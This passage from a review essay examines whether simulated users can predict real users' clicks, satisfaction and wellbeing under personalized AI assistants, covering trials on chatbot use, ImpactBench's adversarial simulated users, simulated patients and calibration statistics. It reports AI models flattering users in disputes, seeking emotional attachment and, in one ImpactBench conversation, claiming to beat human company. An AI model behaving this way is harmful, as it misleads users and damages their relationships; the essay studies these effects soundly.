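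Benomar and colleagues probably report somewhat higher accuracy than a developer would get in everyday use. They kept only the 40 of more than 90 tests that had a reasonably clear result, and a developer can't know before running a test whether its result will be clear. They also compared four ways of asking the question on those same 40 tests and adopted the most accurate. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they mainly used, ratings were right in 78 percent of the tests and yes-or-no answers in 62 percent. With Claude Opus 4.5, ratings were right in 60 percent and yes-or-no answers in 75 percent. Some results in their appendix differ from those in the main text by 5 to 10 points.

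Their baseline also has a weakness, because it is a single answer from the model without a persona, which position bias could affect. The 935 personas saw the two versions in random order, which cancels the kind of position bias that GPT-4o showed in PRISM-X. Asking the model without a persona hundreds of times, also in random order, would give a fairer baseline.

Still, random order can't explain the whole advantage. Accuracy fell to 65 percent for clicks and 30 percent for subscriptions when the same 935 personas included only demographic details. Personas built from public shopping records were about as accurate as the private ones, at 70 percent for clicks and 90 percent for subscriptions. In *SimGym*, accuracy also fell, to 44 percent, when simulated visitors had a shopping goal but no description of the type of buyer. Records of what people bought seem to help a simulator more than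 their age or income does.

Predicting the direction of an effect is often not enough to make a decision. Hut and Masoero sorted each test by whether its result meant launching the new version, rejecting it as harmful, or calling the test inconclusive. The simulation agreed with the real result in 41 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent for guessing. It did badly because simulated customers reacted much too strongly to small changes in a banner, which made weak effects look decisive.

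To correct this, the researchers first simulated the period before each test and adjusted the simulation to match how customers had actually behaved. In 16 tests, this cut the squared error in the estimated effects about 77-fold. But most real effects were small, so forecasting "no effect" for every test would also have given a small error. Shrinking an exaggerated estimate makes it more accurate without showing which version is better.

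The most realistic use of simulated users is to screen ideas before a live test, as Benomar and colleagues propose. Suppose a team has 100 new designs, half of them improvements, and a simulation that judges both kinds correctly 70 percent of the time. It would approve 35 of the 50 improvements and 15 of the 50 others. The team could then run 50 live tests instead of 100, and 70 percent of the designs it tested would be improvements. But it would also discard 15 improvements without finding out that they were good.

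This kind of screening only needs simulated users to be accurate in aggregate, so it doesn't show which version suits Ana. *Simulating Field Experiments for Method Testing* proves that, under certain conditions, replacing people with personas is equivalent to switching to a different panel of people, but the new panel may have different tastes.

### Clicks without satisfaction

Even a perfect forecast of clicks would leave out part of what personalization is for. Suppose Ana opens a recipe app, watches eleven videos without finding anything she wants to cook, and orders a pizza. Judged by viewing time, the app's recommendations did very well. A simulated Ana who also watched eleven videos would predict her engagement accurately, but the developer wouldn't learn from it that she found nothing to cook.

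In Bernard and Balog's study, one recommender that picked its replies from a stock of ready-made answers ranked fourth of nine in accepted recommendations per turn but seventh in satisfaction. Some users said that its suggestions were relevant, but that it was slow, stubborn and prone to misunderstandings.

Simulated users can also show a gap between opinion and action. In one of the company studies by Zhu and colleagues, about 98 percent of simulated customers considered a cheap introductory offer a good deal, but only about 51 percent said they would subscribe. The researchers present such results only as ideas to test with people.

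Bougie and Watanabe report that engagement and satisfaction rose together on a live service, but this result is hard to interpret without knowing how they measured satisfaction. *ConvApparel* offers a clearer comparison because the same shoppers supplied both measures. Their satisfaction score was 0.38 with the good recommender and 0.23 with the bad one, and reports of frustration rose from 0.06 to 0.16. Both differences were highly significant. Their acceptance rate for recommendations was 10.8 percent lower with the bad recommender, but this difference was not statistically significant.

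A drop of that size would matter a lot to a shop, so the result doesn't mean that acceptances were unaffected. But a researcher who checked a simulator only against acceptances might approve one that treated the two recommenders alike, even though real shoppers clearly felt the difference.

These shoppers were paid participants who bought nothing, so *ConvApparel* is not a field study. A live service could make the same comparison during an ordinary A/B test by asking a random sample of each version's users how satisfied they were. If simulated users answered the same question before the test, the service could check the simulated users' predictions of clicks and satisfaction separately.

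## Wellbeing over weeks and months

Ana can be happy with an assistant without being any better off, just as she can watch recipe videos all evening without finding anything to cook. Suppose she has quarreled with her sister and asks the assistant whether she was in the wrong. It replies that she had every right to be angry. Ana rates the answer 9 out of 10 and doesn't call her sister for a month. A simulated user that predicted the 9 would be accurate about her satisfaction, but the developer wouldn't learn from it that she went a month without calling her sister.

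A rating covers the conversation, but the conversation's effect on Ana's life depends on what she does next and what she would have done otherwise. Half an hour with a friendly chatbot may help someone who would have spent it alone and harm someone who would have spent it with a friend, even if both give the chat the same score. Enjoyment and habit also don't always go together. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it, because people sometimes keep wanting things, such as gambling, that they enjoy less and less.

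### How researchers measure wellbeing

Researchers usually give people the same questionnaires before and after a period of use. Standard ones measure loneliness, life satisfaction, anxiety, depression, and time spent with family and friends. Studies of chatbots add scales for emotional dependence, such as distress when separated from the chatbot, and for compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life. A user's dependence and satisfaction can rise together.

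These are all self-reports. Researchers often express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people normally differ. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. That is too small to notice in one person, but it could matter across hundreds of millions of users.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a study in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. At the start and end, participants reported their loneliness, how much they socialized, their dependence on the chatbot and any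 problematic use of it.

The differences between the groups were small. People given personal topics ended up very slightly lonelier than those who chose their own (a coefficient of 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4), but slightly less dependent on the chatbot. People who used either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, though this advantage faded among heavy users.

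Random assignment normally lets researchers attribute such differences to the chatbot, but that inference is weaker here. Fang and colleagues held daily use constant when comparing the groups, even though the voices affected daily use. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. At six minutes a day, the adjusted comparison therefore sets typical users of the expressive voice against unusually keen text users. If longer use goes with loneliness, the adjustment would also make the voices look better than they were.

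Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, socialized less and depended on the chatbot more, even after the researchers accounted for their initial scores. However, the researchers did not assign people to long or short use, so this result does not show that longer use caused these outcomes. For example, a participant whose friend moved away in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

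The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the four weeks, which could be an effect of ChatGPT or, as Fang and colleagues note, of holidays and the season. The trial did not vary how much information the chatbot had about its user, so it cannot show whether personalization helps or harms.

### Friendlier models, with and without memory

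*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 British adults chatted with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial, led by Hannah Rose Kirk, who also led PRISM-X, randomly varied how hard the model tried to form a relationship, whether the conversations were about personal matters or politics, and whether the model could see the participant's earlier chats.

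The researchers controlled the model's behavior with a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and the steering vector is another such list, trained to change the model's replies when added to them. Adding it makes the replies warmer, more humorous and more likely to mention the model's own feelings or experiences. Subtracting it makes them colder and more formal. The researchers multiplied the vector by values from −1 to 1 to produce five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, from the most relationship-avoiding to the most relationship-seeking.

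In their first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. The average helpfulness ratings were almost identical. A benchmark based on one conversation would therefore overestimate how much people will like a warm assistant a month later, even if its simulated users predicted the first-day ratings perfectly. PRISM-X participants had also rewarded sycophancy and relationship-seeking in short sessions.

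Attachment developed differently. People with relationship-seeking versions reported about 6 points more sadness at the end of conversations, and the difference grew over the month. They were also more interested in future AI companionship, by a similar margin, but they came to feel less understood by the model. Most of the general rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the model, so some of it may be ordinary regret at finishing something.

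Relationship-seeking had no measurable effect on people's wellbeing. Its estimated effect on emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was 0.00 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Its estimated effect on social health, which combined loneliness and social connections, was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). A large average effect within a month is therefore unlikely, but a few people could have been seriously harmed without changing the average much, and some effects may take longer to appear.

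Kirk and colleagues looked for such people by sorting participants by whether their liking and their sadness at parting had risen or fallen. For 23 percent, liking fell while sadness rose, a pattern the researchers describe as a sign of dependency. Random variation alone would produce this pattern in some people, so the 23 percent is not an estimate of how many became dependent. The comparison between randomized groups is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

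Memory had even less effect. Participants noticed it, rating the model's memory at 83.6 out of 100 when it could see earlier chats and 33.0 when it couldn't. But memory made no significant difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the model, or to their emotional or social health. It did make the model seem slightly more like a friend (3 points) and AI in general seem more conscious (4.5 points). The comparison used the whole sample, so its margin of error for wellbeing should be about as small as the one for relationship-seeking.

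This is the best available evidence here on personalization and wellbeing, but it covers only one narrow kind of personalization, in which the model remembered a few weeks of short conversations on assigned types of topics. An assistant that remembers years of someone's medical problems, or reminds a lonely user of a friend's birthday, might do much more good, while one that remembers which compliments sway a user might do more harm.

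The trial also gives reason to doubt users' ratings of how personalized an assistant is. Among participants whose model had no memory, those with relationship-seeking versions rated it 13 points more personalized than the others did. A simulated user that copied this judgment accurately would also rate a friendly assistant as more personalized, even if the assistant had no memory of the user.

People can make the opposite mistake too. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) had 162 Americans chat with a companion bot for ten minutes. For a random half, the bot continually adjusted its style to match the user's. This kept its language closer to theirs, but participants found this version less satisfying and judged it less adaptive than one with a fixed style. The researchers suspect that the shifting style made the bot seem incoherent. They did not measure wellbeing, but their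 result shows that an assistant can adapt successfully by an automatic measure and still feel less personal.

### Advice that people like too much

Ana's quarrel with her sister resembles the conflicts in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compared advice from 11 AI models with advice from people and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 49 percent more often. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total.

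In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them in the wrong, and read a reply that either sided with them or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight turns. Half, chosen at random, talked to a model that endorsed their behavior about as often as commercial models do, and the other half talked to one that was less likely to agree.

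After discussing their own conflicts, people who used the agreeable model considered themselves 25 percent more in the right than people who used the other model. They were also 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for the imagined disputes. Yet people trusted the agreeable model more and were keener to use it again. In a preprint with the same title, which covered two of the three experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated the quality of the agreeable model's answers 9 percent higher.

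The researchers assigned the models at random, so these results are causal. They show that an answer can please people more while making them less willing to settle a quarrel. This also harms the other person in the quarrel, who never rates the assistant.

It is less clear whether the participants themselves were worse off. They stated their intentions after a single conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologized. Nobody independent judged who was to blame in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to become more confident. The experiments also compared two AI models, so part of the gap may come from the less agreeable model encouraging people to reconcile. None of the experiments varied what the model knew about the user. Personalization could still make the problem worse if an assistant learned from Ana's ratings that she likes to be told she is right.

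### A year on Character.AI

Longer studies exist, but they don't control who uses what. Character.AI is a service where people chat with invented characters, including friends, partners and therapists. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 of its American users once. More intensive users reported higher wellbeing, but people who used the chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing. People with few friends were also more likely to seek companionship there, so loneliness may have preceded their chatbot use.

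*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. It measured wellbeing with questions from an inventory of thriving and asked how much time people spent with others in person.

How intensively people used the chatbots at the start had no significant direct association with their wellbeing a year later, but it did have a very small indirect one. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those who were heavy users at the second survey had lower wellbeing than their earlier answers would predict. Overall, this indirect association amounted to a 0.03 standard deviation decrease in wellbeing for each standard deviation increase in initial intensity.

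Time with other people seemed to account for much of the link. Each standard deviation of intensity at the second survey was associated with 0.17 less time with others in person, and each standard deviation of that time was associated with about 0.14 higher wellbeing. The indirect association is the product of the two, about −0.02.

According to the paper's subtitle, companionship predicts lower wellbeing "through lower human interaction", but the timing of the surveys doesn't establish this order, because the later chatbot use, the time with others and the later wellbeing all come from the same survey. Someone who became depressed in the spring might then have stopped seeing friends and turned to a chatbot. Nearly two thirds of the original participants didn't return, and although the researchers adjusted some of their analyses for this, they can't know how the missing people were doing.

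The table shows what each of these studies can contribute to the question of personalization and wellbeing.

| Study | People and duration | What the researchers randomized | Was personalization varied? | Wellbeing outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981, four weeks | Text or voice; topic | No | Loneliness, socializing |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, four weeks | Relationship-seeking; topic; memory | Yes, memory of earlier chats | Emotional and social health |
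| Brandt and Wang | 162, ten minutes | Matching the user's style; avatar | Yes, style | None |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2,405, one session | Sycophancy | No | None (intentions only) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,182, then 439 a year later | Nothing | No | Thriving |

Only Kirk and colleagues' trial combines random assignment, a form of personalization and a measure of wellbeing, so very little human data exists for testing whether simulated users can predict how personalization affects people's lives.

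### How ImpactBench tests for harm

Developers can't wait a year before releasing each model, so some researchers test for harmful behavior with simulated users. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, released by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues in October 2026, is a large example. It draws on 26 existing or newly submitted benchmarks on subjects such as mental health, learning and emotional dependence. A language model turned these benchmarks into 809 behaviors that a judge can look for in a conversation, and experts on the team reviewed the behaviors. An assistant should show 460 of them, such as encouraging the user to see friends, and avoid the other 349, such as claiming to understand the user better than anyone else does.

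For each behavior, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote three scenarios, and then a teenage and an adult version of each. Each scenario gives the simulated user a persona, a reason for seeking help, a hidden goal of making the assistant fail, and moves for particular turns. In one, a learner who can't decide between a design course and a programming course asks the assistant to choose. On the third turn, the learner might add that enrollment is about to close.

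Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user for up to six turns. Before each message, it privately plans how to steer the conversation toward the next move. It is instructed to persist and to change tactics if the assistant deflects, and a program adds typing errors to make its messages look more natural. GPT-5.6 Luna, the judge, then reads the conversation and decides whether the behavior occurred, without being told whether the behavior is good or bad.

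Testing ten assistants this way produced 48,540 conversations. The assistants showed the desirable behaviors in 68.7 percent of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1 percent. They differed much more on harmful behaviors, where their scores ranged from 29.8 to 68.4 percent.

In one conversation close to Ana's situation, a simulated user complained that a sister had responded to work stress with unwanted advice. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash at first distinguished its responses from human understanding. When the user pressed the comparison, it called itself a better outlet than "a flawed human conversation". This claim would not have appeared in a test that stopped after the first reply.

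### What the checks on ImpactBench cover

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues checked many parts of this process. Ten experts from the team rated the simulated user's realism in 86 conversations, giving an average score of 3.07 out of 4. They considered 81 percent of the conversations somewhat or very realistic, and judged that the simulated user applied significant or extreme pressure in 71 percent.

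The realism rating shows that informed readers found the simulated users plausible, not that real users would behave this way or that an assistant with a better score leaves people less lonely. A conversation with an unhappy teenager can be believable without predicting how real teenagers will respond to an app. The raters also belonged to the project and did not compare the simulated conversations with real ones.

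Nineteen outside experts then reviewed a sample of the results. The judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3 percent of cases, but this figure covers only four of the 809 behaviors and apparently rests on 36 conversations, at nine per behavior. On the same four behaviors, pairs of experts agreed in only 44 to 73 percent of cases. The experts also assessed whether the sample conversations properly tested the behaviors. Of their 33 assessments, 20 were yes, three were no, and ten were unsure.

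The choice of models may also have biased the results. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was one of the ten assistants and came second on desirable behaviors. GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same model family, came first, and Claude Sonnet 5, which played the users, came third. These three may be the best-behaved models, but preference leakage may also have raised the scores of the judge's family.

Some scores may also reflect how the behaviors were defined more than how the assistants acted. All ten assistants failed every test for one set of harmful behaviors, those that interfere with users' planning. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn that the scoring rules need another look before anyone blames the assistants. Assistants also avoided inviting the user to continue or return only 1.7 percent of the time. This finding is less alarming if the judge counts an ordinary offer of further help as such an invitation.

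Even a correctly scored behavior may have no measurable effect on wellbeing. Several of ImpactBench's tests penalize signs of affection and claims of human feeling, so Kirk and colleagues' warmest model would probably score much worse than their coldest. Those scores would have been correct about attachment, which the warm models increased, but wrong as a forecast of wellbeing, which showed no such difference in that month.

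The researchers describe their scores as proxies for human impact, and write that passing a test of whether an AI supports independence does not show that users become more independent. They add that six turns cannot capture slow processes such as growing dependence or the loss of a skill.

### Simulated patients

People in a mental health crisis are among those an assistant could harm most, and they are particularly hard to imitate. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) tested how well several language models play patients talking to a doctor. The simulated patients were reasonably accurate about medicine but too polite, orderly and coherent, and they lacked the changing emotions of real patients.

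In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) tried to give simulated patients something closer to a psychology. They started from 516 published psychotherapy cases, which GPT-5 expanded into 3,096 patient profiles. An observer model turns each profile into a network of thoughts, emotions, behaviors, bodily sensations and outside events, with arrows showing which ones cause or reinforce others. For example, anxiety may lead a patient to avoid talking about a problem, which increases their isolation and, in turn, their anxiety. Some connections stay hidden at first, as they might for a patient who hasn't noticed them.

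Another model, the actor, plays the patient. To train it, the researchers had the observer reconstruct the network from each simulated conversation, then trained the actor to favor conversations that led to a network close to the original. This rewards the actor for staying consistent with the patient's invented psychology. As with other persona-consistency training, it doesn't guarantee that any real patient's psychology works that way.

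Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees then tested SimAI against three older simulators. Each described a patient with a condition they knew how to treat, then interviewed four simulated versions of that patient for 15 minutes each, without knowing which system produced which version. On a scale from 1 to 5, SimAI scored highest for authenticity (4.60) and resemblance to real patients (4.47). One evaluator praised its short, exhausted answers, such as "Numb" and "Not sure". But SimAI scored 3.87 for staying in its role, compared with 4.47 for the best of the others.

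This is stronger evidence of realism than ImpactBench has, because most clinicians have met real patients and these clinicians could ask their own questions. They were still judging how the simulated patients seemed, however, and a simulated patient who behaves realistically in a 15-minute interview with a clinician may not do so over weeks of late-night conversations with a chatbot.

Li and colleagues used 42 simulated users to test three AI models for dangerous responses, such as reinforcing a delusion, in long conversations. GPT-4o was the riskiest and Claude Opus 4.5 the safest, with Gemini 3 Pro in between. The failures resembled those that psychologists had found by playing vulnerable users themselves. This comparison with an independent method is a useful check, but the psychologists were also acting. Li and colleagues write that the simulator needs further validation against long-term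 data from real people.

### A direct comparison, but about medicine

None of these studies tested whether results from simulated users predict loneliness, life satisfaction or any other wellbeing outcome in real people. The closest comparison is about medical decisions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom invented medical cases, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either one of three AI models or whatever source they would normally use.

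The models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time when they were given the full case directly. People who used the same models named one less than 34.5 percent of the time, which was worse than the control group, and they were no better than the control group at deciding what to do.

In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 66 to 73 percent of the time, but users often did not include it in their final answer.

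Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a language model in place of each participant. The AI models scored better with these simulated users than with people. The simulated results didn't reproduce the variation among people and correlated only weakly with the human results. One likely reason is that a simulated patient that reports its symptoms fully and accepts the advice avoids both points where real conversations went wrong.

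This evidence is about decisions in invented cases, made within one sitting, and the models weren't personalized, so it can't show how badly a simulation would predict wellbeing. But the participants decided right after the conversation, with the advice still in front of them. A forecast of their loneliness a month later would also have to account for everything else that happened that month.

Kirk and colleagues' trial could provide a more relevant test. Simulated users could hold 20 conversations with the same five versions of the model and fill in the same questionnaires. Predicting the effect on wellbeing would prove little, because a simulator that always predicted no change would be right. But the trial's participants also tired of the warm versions, whose advantage fell from 11 points to 4, even as they became sadder to leave them. It would be harder for simulated users to reproduce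 both of these changes.

### Why test on simulated users anyway

The best argument for simulated users in this area is that some experiments on people would be wrong, such as randomly assigning suicidal teenagers to the AI model most likely to encourage suicide. Even Kirk and colleagues' trial, which used relatively mild models and adults from the general population, needed ethical approval and continuous monitoring. Researchers can test the most dangerous model on a simulated teenager a thousand times without hurting anyone. They can also do this before release, while a study of real users can begin only after some people have been exposed to the model.

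Simulated users are also better suited to finding failures than to predicting average outcomes. If an assistant tells a simulated user to stop taking medication, the developer has a transcript showing that this can happen. A clinician can read it and judge whether a real patient could plausibly have written the same messages. The simulated user doesn't have to be typical for this purpose, and one who pushes the assistant unusually hard may be more useful.

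For the same reason, such tests can't show how common a failure is. Assistants showed harmful behavior in 47 percent of ImpactBench's relevant conversations, but its users were trying to provoke it. Suppose that assistants give in to similar pressure just as often in ordinary use. If one conversation in a thousand involves such pressure, it would cause a failure in about one conversation in 2,000. If one in ten does, the rate would be about one in 20. The benchmark doesn't measure how common such pressure is, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that its failure rates should not be read as rates in ordinary use.

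A test that finds no failures is also much weaker evidence than one that finds a failure. If an assistant behaved safely with all 42 of Li and colleagues' simulated users, its true failure rate with users of that kind could be as high as 7 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The rate for real users could be even higher, because simulated emotional conversations cover a narrower range than real ones, and the simulator may never produce a user like the person most at risk.

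## What statistics can recover from an imperfect simulated user

Suppose 60 percent of people prefer assistant A to assistant B, and a simulated user picks A at random 60 percent of the time, regardless of whom it represents. Its average matches the population's, but it agrees with the person it represents only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), the rate expected by chance.

A simulation can match a group's average exactly and still be wrong about most of the individuals in it. If 60 of 100 people and 60 of their 100 simulated copies choose A, the number of copies that match their originals can be anywhere from 20 to 100. PRISM-X similarly found near-perfect agreement on averages but poor agreement on individual favorites.

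Statistical methods can make good use of a simulator's averages when they are accurate, and can correct them with some data from real people when they are not. But no statistical method can infer what an individual user, such as Ana, wants from the output of a simulator that lacks that information.

### Personas as a different panel

Some programs improve a product by trial and error. For example, an ad-writing program may submit an ad, receive a score, edit its instructions and try again. In *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*, Kang (2026) asks when such a program, or "method", can get its scores from simulated people instead of a field experiment with real customers.

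Kang proves that replacing people with personas is legitimate, as far as the method is concerned, exactly when two conditions hold. The method must receive only an aggregate outcome, such as an average score, not individual responses. The evaluation must also depend only on the submitted artifact (here, the ad), not on who or what produced it. The replacement is then equivalent to moving the test from New York to Jakarta, which changes the panel of judges but not the rules.

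The proof works because, under these conditions, the only information a method can get about its judges is the probability that they give each score to each artifact. The probability of a series of submissions and scores is the product of the method's chances of submitting each artifact, given the scores so far, and the judges' chances of giving each artifact its score. Replacing people with personas changes only the judges' chances. To show that any such change counts as a change of panel, Kang imagines a panel with one member who scores as the human panel would, then replaces that member with one who scores as the personas would. This replacement turns the human test into the simulated one.

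This construction works for any two sets of judges, so personas that loved every ad people hate would also satisfy the theorem. Kang accepts this and argues that matching scores are neither necessary nor expected, just as people in New York and Jakarta may like different ads. The theorem therefore shows that replacing people with personas preserves the form of the contest, but it doesn't guarantee the same winner.

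Even preference leakage, a model judge's bias toward models trained on its own writing, is compatible with both conditions. A judge that reacts to traces of its own style in an answer is still judging only the answer. But telling the judge which company built the assistant would break the second condition.

Kang also shows why the method must not have access to individual votes. Suppose two judges vote on an ad and the benchmark reports only whether they disagree. Human judges each approve ad X 10 percent of the time and ad Y 40 percent, while personas each approve X 90 percent of the time and Y 60 percent. Both panels disagree about X in 18 percent of cases and about Y in 48 percent, so the reported results are the same for both panels. But a method with access to the votes could submit X and switch to Y if the first judge approved. It would switch 10 percent of the time with human judges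 and 90 percent with personas.

A personalizing assistant usually needs the information that is missing under the first condition. If Ana rejects a recipe because it is too long, the assistant has to know that Ana was the one who rejected it. The individual tuning in PRISM-X also depended on records of who preferred which answer. Replacing the people in such training data with personas would change the panel, and the assistant could also learn the personas' individual habits, such as announcing every preference at the start.

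A developer can still meet the condition when comparing finished assistants. The artifact is then the whole assistant, including its rules for adapting to users. Each assistant could adapt freely to a thousand simulated users, as long as the developer's method received only one average score per assistant. But the theorem would not show that real users value personalization as much as the simulated ones do.

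### Enough personas for a clear answer

Kang's other result gives the number of personas needed to tell two artifacts apart. This number depends on a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared difference between the artifacts' average scores divided by twice the variance of individual scores. Using (2 / ratio) × ln(1/δ) personas for each artifact is enough to keep the risk of choosing the wrong one below δ.

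Suppose two ads differ by 0.1 points on average, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is 0.01 / 2, or 0.005, so keeping the risk to 5 percent requires about 1,200 personas per ad. This estimate is conservative; if the scores follow a normal distribution, an exact calculation gives about 540 per ad.

Kang applied the formula to a program that improves ads for eight invented products. A language model rated each ad while playing personas built from real people's survey answers. Detecting a single step of improvement required between 46 and 1,303 personas, depending on the product. The program had used 200, enough for only three of the eight products, and Kang's more cautious suggestion of 500 would be enough for five. Even the larger numbers allow an error rate of up to 10 percent, because the calculation excludes the 5 percent of comparisons that are hardest to decide.

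These numbers show how many personas are needed to learn which ad the personas prefer. Adding more makes the answer more precise, but no more likely to match what real people prefer.

### How many people a simulator is worth

In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) show how extra simulated answers can mislead. Suppose 40 percent of people would answer yes to a question, but 60 percent of simulated respondents would. The confidence interval from a handful of simulated answers is wide enough to include the true 40 percent, but with thousands of answers it narrows around 60 percent and excludes the true figure.

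Huang and colleagues therefore limit the number of simulated answers. They take questions that people have already answered and calculate intervals from one simulated answer per question, then two, then three. They stop before the intervals begin to miss the human results too often, and use that number of answers for the new question. If the simulator is poor, the number is small and the interval is wide.

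They show that, for yes-or-no questions, this number measures how many real people would provide as much information as the simulator. They compare the model to a call center with a fixed staff, where a randomly chosen employee gives each simulated answer. Someone who calls a thousand times learns the staff's opinions very precisely, but if the center has six employees, the caller has learned only what those six people think.

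A rough calculation shows how few people it takes to match a simulator's accuracy. If the true share is p, a random sample of k people has a typical squared error of p × (1 − p) / k. In the example, the simulator is off by 20 points, a squared error of 0.04, and a sample of six people would typically do as well (0.4 × 0.6 / 6 = 0.04). For a question that splits people evenly, a million simulated answers that are five points off are about as accurate as a sample of 100 people. If they are two points off, they are about as accurate as a sample of 625.

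The method needs many past questions. For yes-or-no questions and a target of 95 percent, Huang and colleagues guarantee that the interval contains the truth with a probability of at least roughly 95 percent minus √(2/m), where m is the number of past questions. That minimum is only 81 percent with 100 questions, and it would be 48 percent if each of SimulatorArena's nine assistants counted as a past question. The actual probability could be much higher. The method also assumes that the new question comes from the same pool as the old ones, but an assistant with a new kind of memory might not resemble any that people have rated.

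Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern in *This human study did not involve human subjects* about the common practice of trusting a simulator because it matched people in a related study. They consider this practice useful for exploring ideas but not for confirming them, for which they recommend statistical calibration that combines simulated answers with human answers to the question being studied.

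### Correcting the average with 200 people

The best-known form of calibration comes from *Prediction-Powered Inference* by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023). It corrects a large set of predictions with a small set of real measurements, and it works with any prediction model, however biased. In this case, the predictions are simulated ratings and the measurements are human ones:

corrected average = average simulated rating in the large set + average of (human rating − simulated rating) in the paired set

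Suppose simulated users give an assistant an average of 4.2 out of 5 over 10,000 cases. In a separate set of 200 cases, both a simulated user and the real person rate the assistant. The simulated ratings average 4.3 and the human ones 3.8. The simulated ratings are half a point too high on average, so the corrected average is 4.2 − 0.5 = 3.7.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the variance of this estimate as the variance of the simulated ratings divided by the size of the large set, plus the variance of the gap between human and simulated ratings divided by the size of the paired set.

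Suppose both kinds of ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.37, close to the figures for the best judges of personalized answers in Zhang and colleagues' study. The variance of the gap is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.37 = 1.26. The variance of the estimate is then 1/10,000 + 1.26/200 = 0.0064, and its standard error is 0.080. The 200 human ratings alone have a variance of 1/200 = 0.005 and a standard error of 0.071. The correction removes the simulator's bias, but the corrected estimate is less precise than one from the human ratings alone.

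Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the simulator a weight, λ:

weighted estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average in the large set − simulated average in the paired set)

A weight of 1 applies the full correction, giving 3.8 + (4.2 − 4.3) = 3.7, and a weight of 0 leaves the simulator out, giving 3.8. The weight that minimizes the estimate's variance is the covariance between human and simulated ratings, divided by the variance of the simulated ratings and by 1 + n/N, where n and N are the sizes of the paired and large sets. Here the covariance divided by the variance is 0.37 and 1 + n/N is 1.02, so the weight is about 0.36 and the estimate is 3.8 − 0.036, or about 3.76.

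This version of the formula shows that the simulator's half-point upward bias cancels out. The simulator contributes only evidence that the 200 paired cases went slightly better than usual, and the weight determines how much that evidence counts.

| Method | Estimate (correlation 0.37) | 95% margin | Estimate (correlation 0.8) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated ratings only | 4.20 | ±0.02 | 4.20 | ±0.02 |
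| 200 human ratings only | 3.80 | ±0.14 | 3.80 | ±0.14 |
| Full correction | 3.70 | ±0.16 | 3.70 | ±0.09 |
| Best weight | 3.76 | ±0.13 | 3.72 | ±0.08 |

The uncorrected simulated average has by far the smallest margin of error, but that margin reflects only random noise and not the simulator's bias.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies the same estimator to evaluation metrics and notes that any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, even if the predictions are biased. But developers have to estimate the best weight from their data, which adds some error when the human sample is small.

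### What the simulator adds to a human sample

With the best weight and unlimited simulated ratings, the variance of the estimate is the variance from human ratings alone multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between human and simulated ratings. Adding simulated ratings to n human ratings therefore gives the same precision as n / (1 − ρ²) human ratings alone. At a correlation of 0.37, 200 human ratings become equivalent to 200 / 0.863, or about 232. At 0.8, they become equivalent to 200 / 0.36, or about 556. Doubling the effective number of human ratings requires a correlation of about 0.71.

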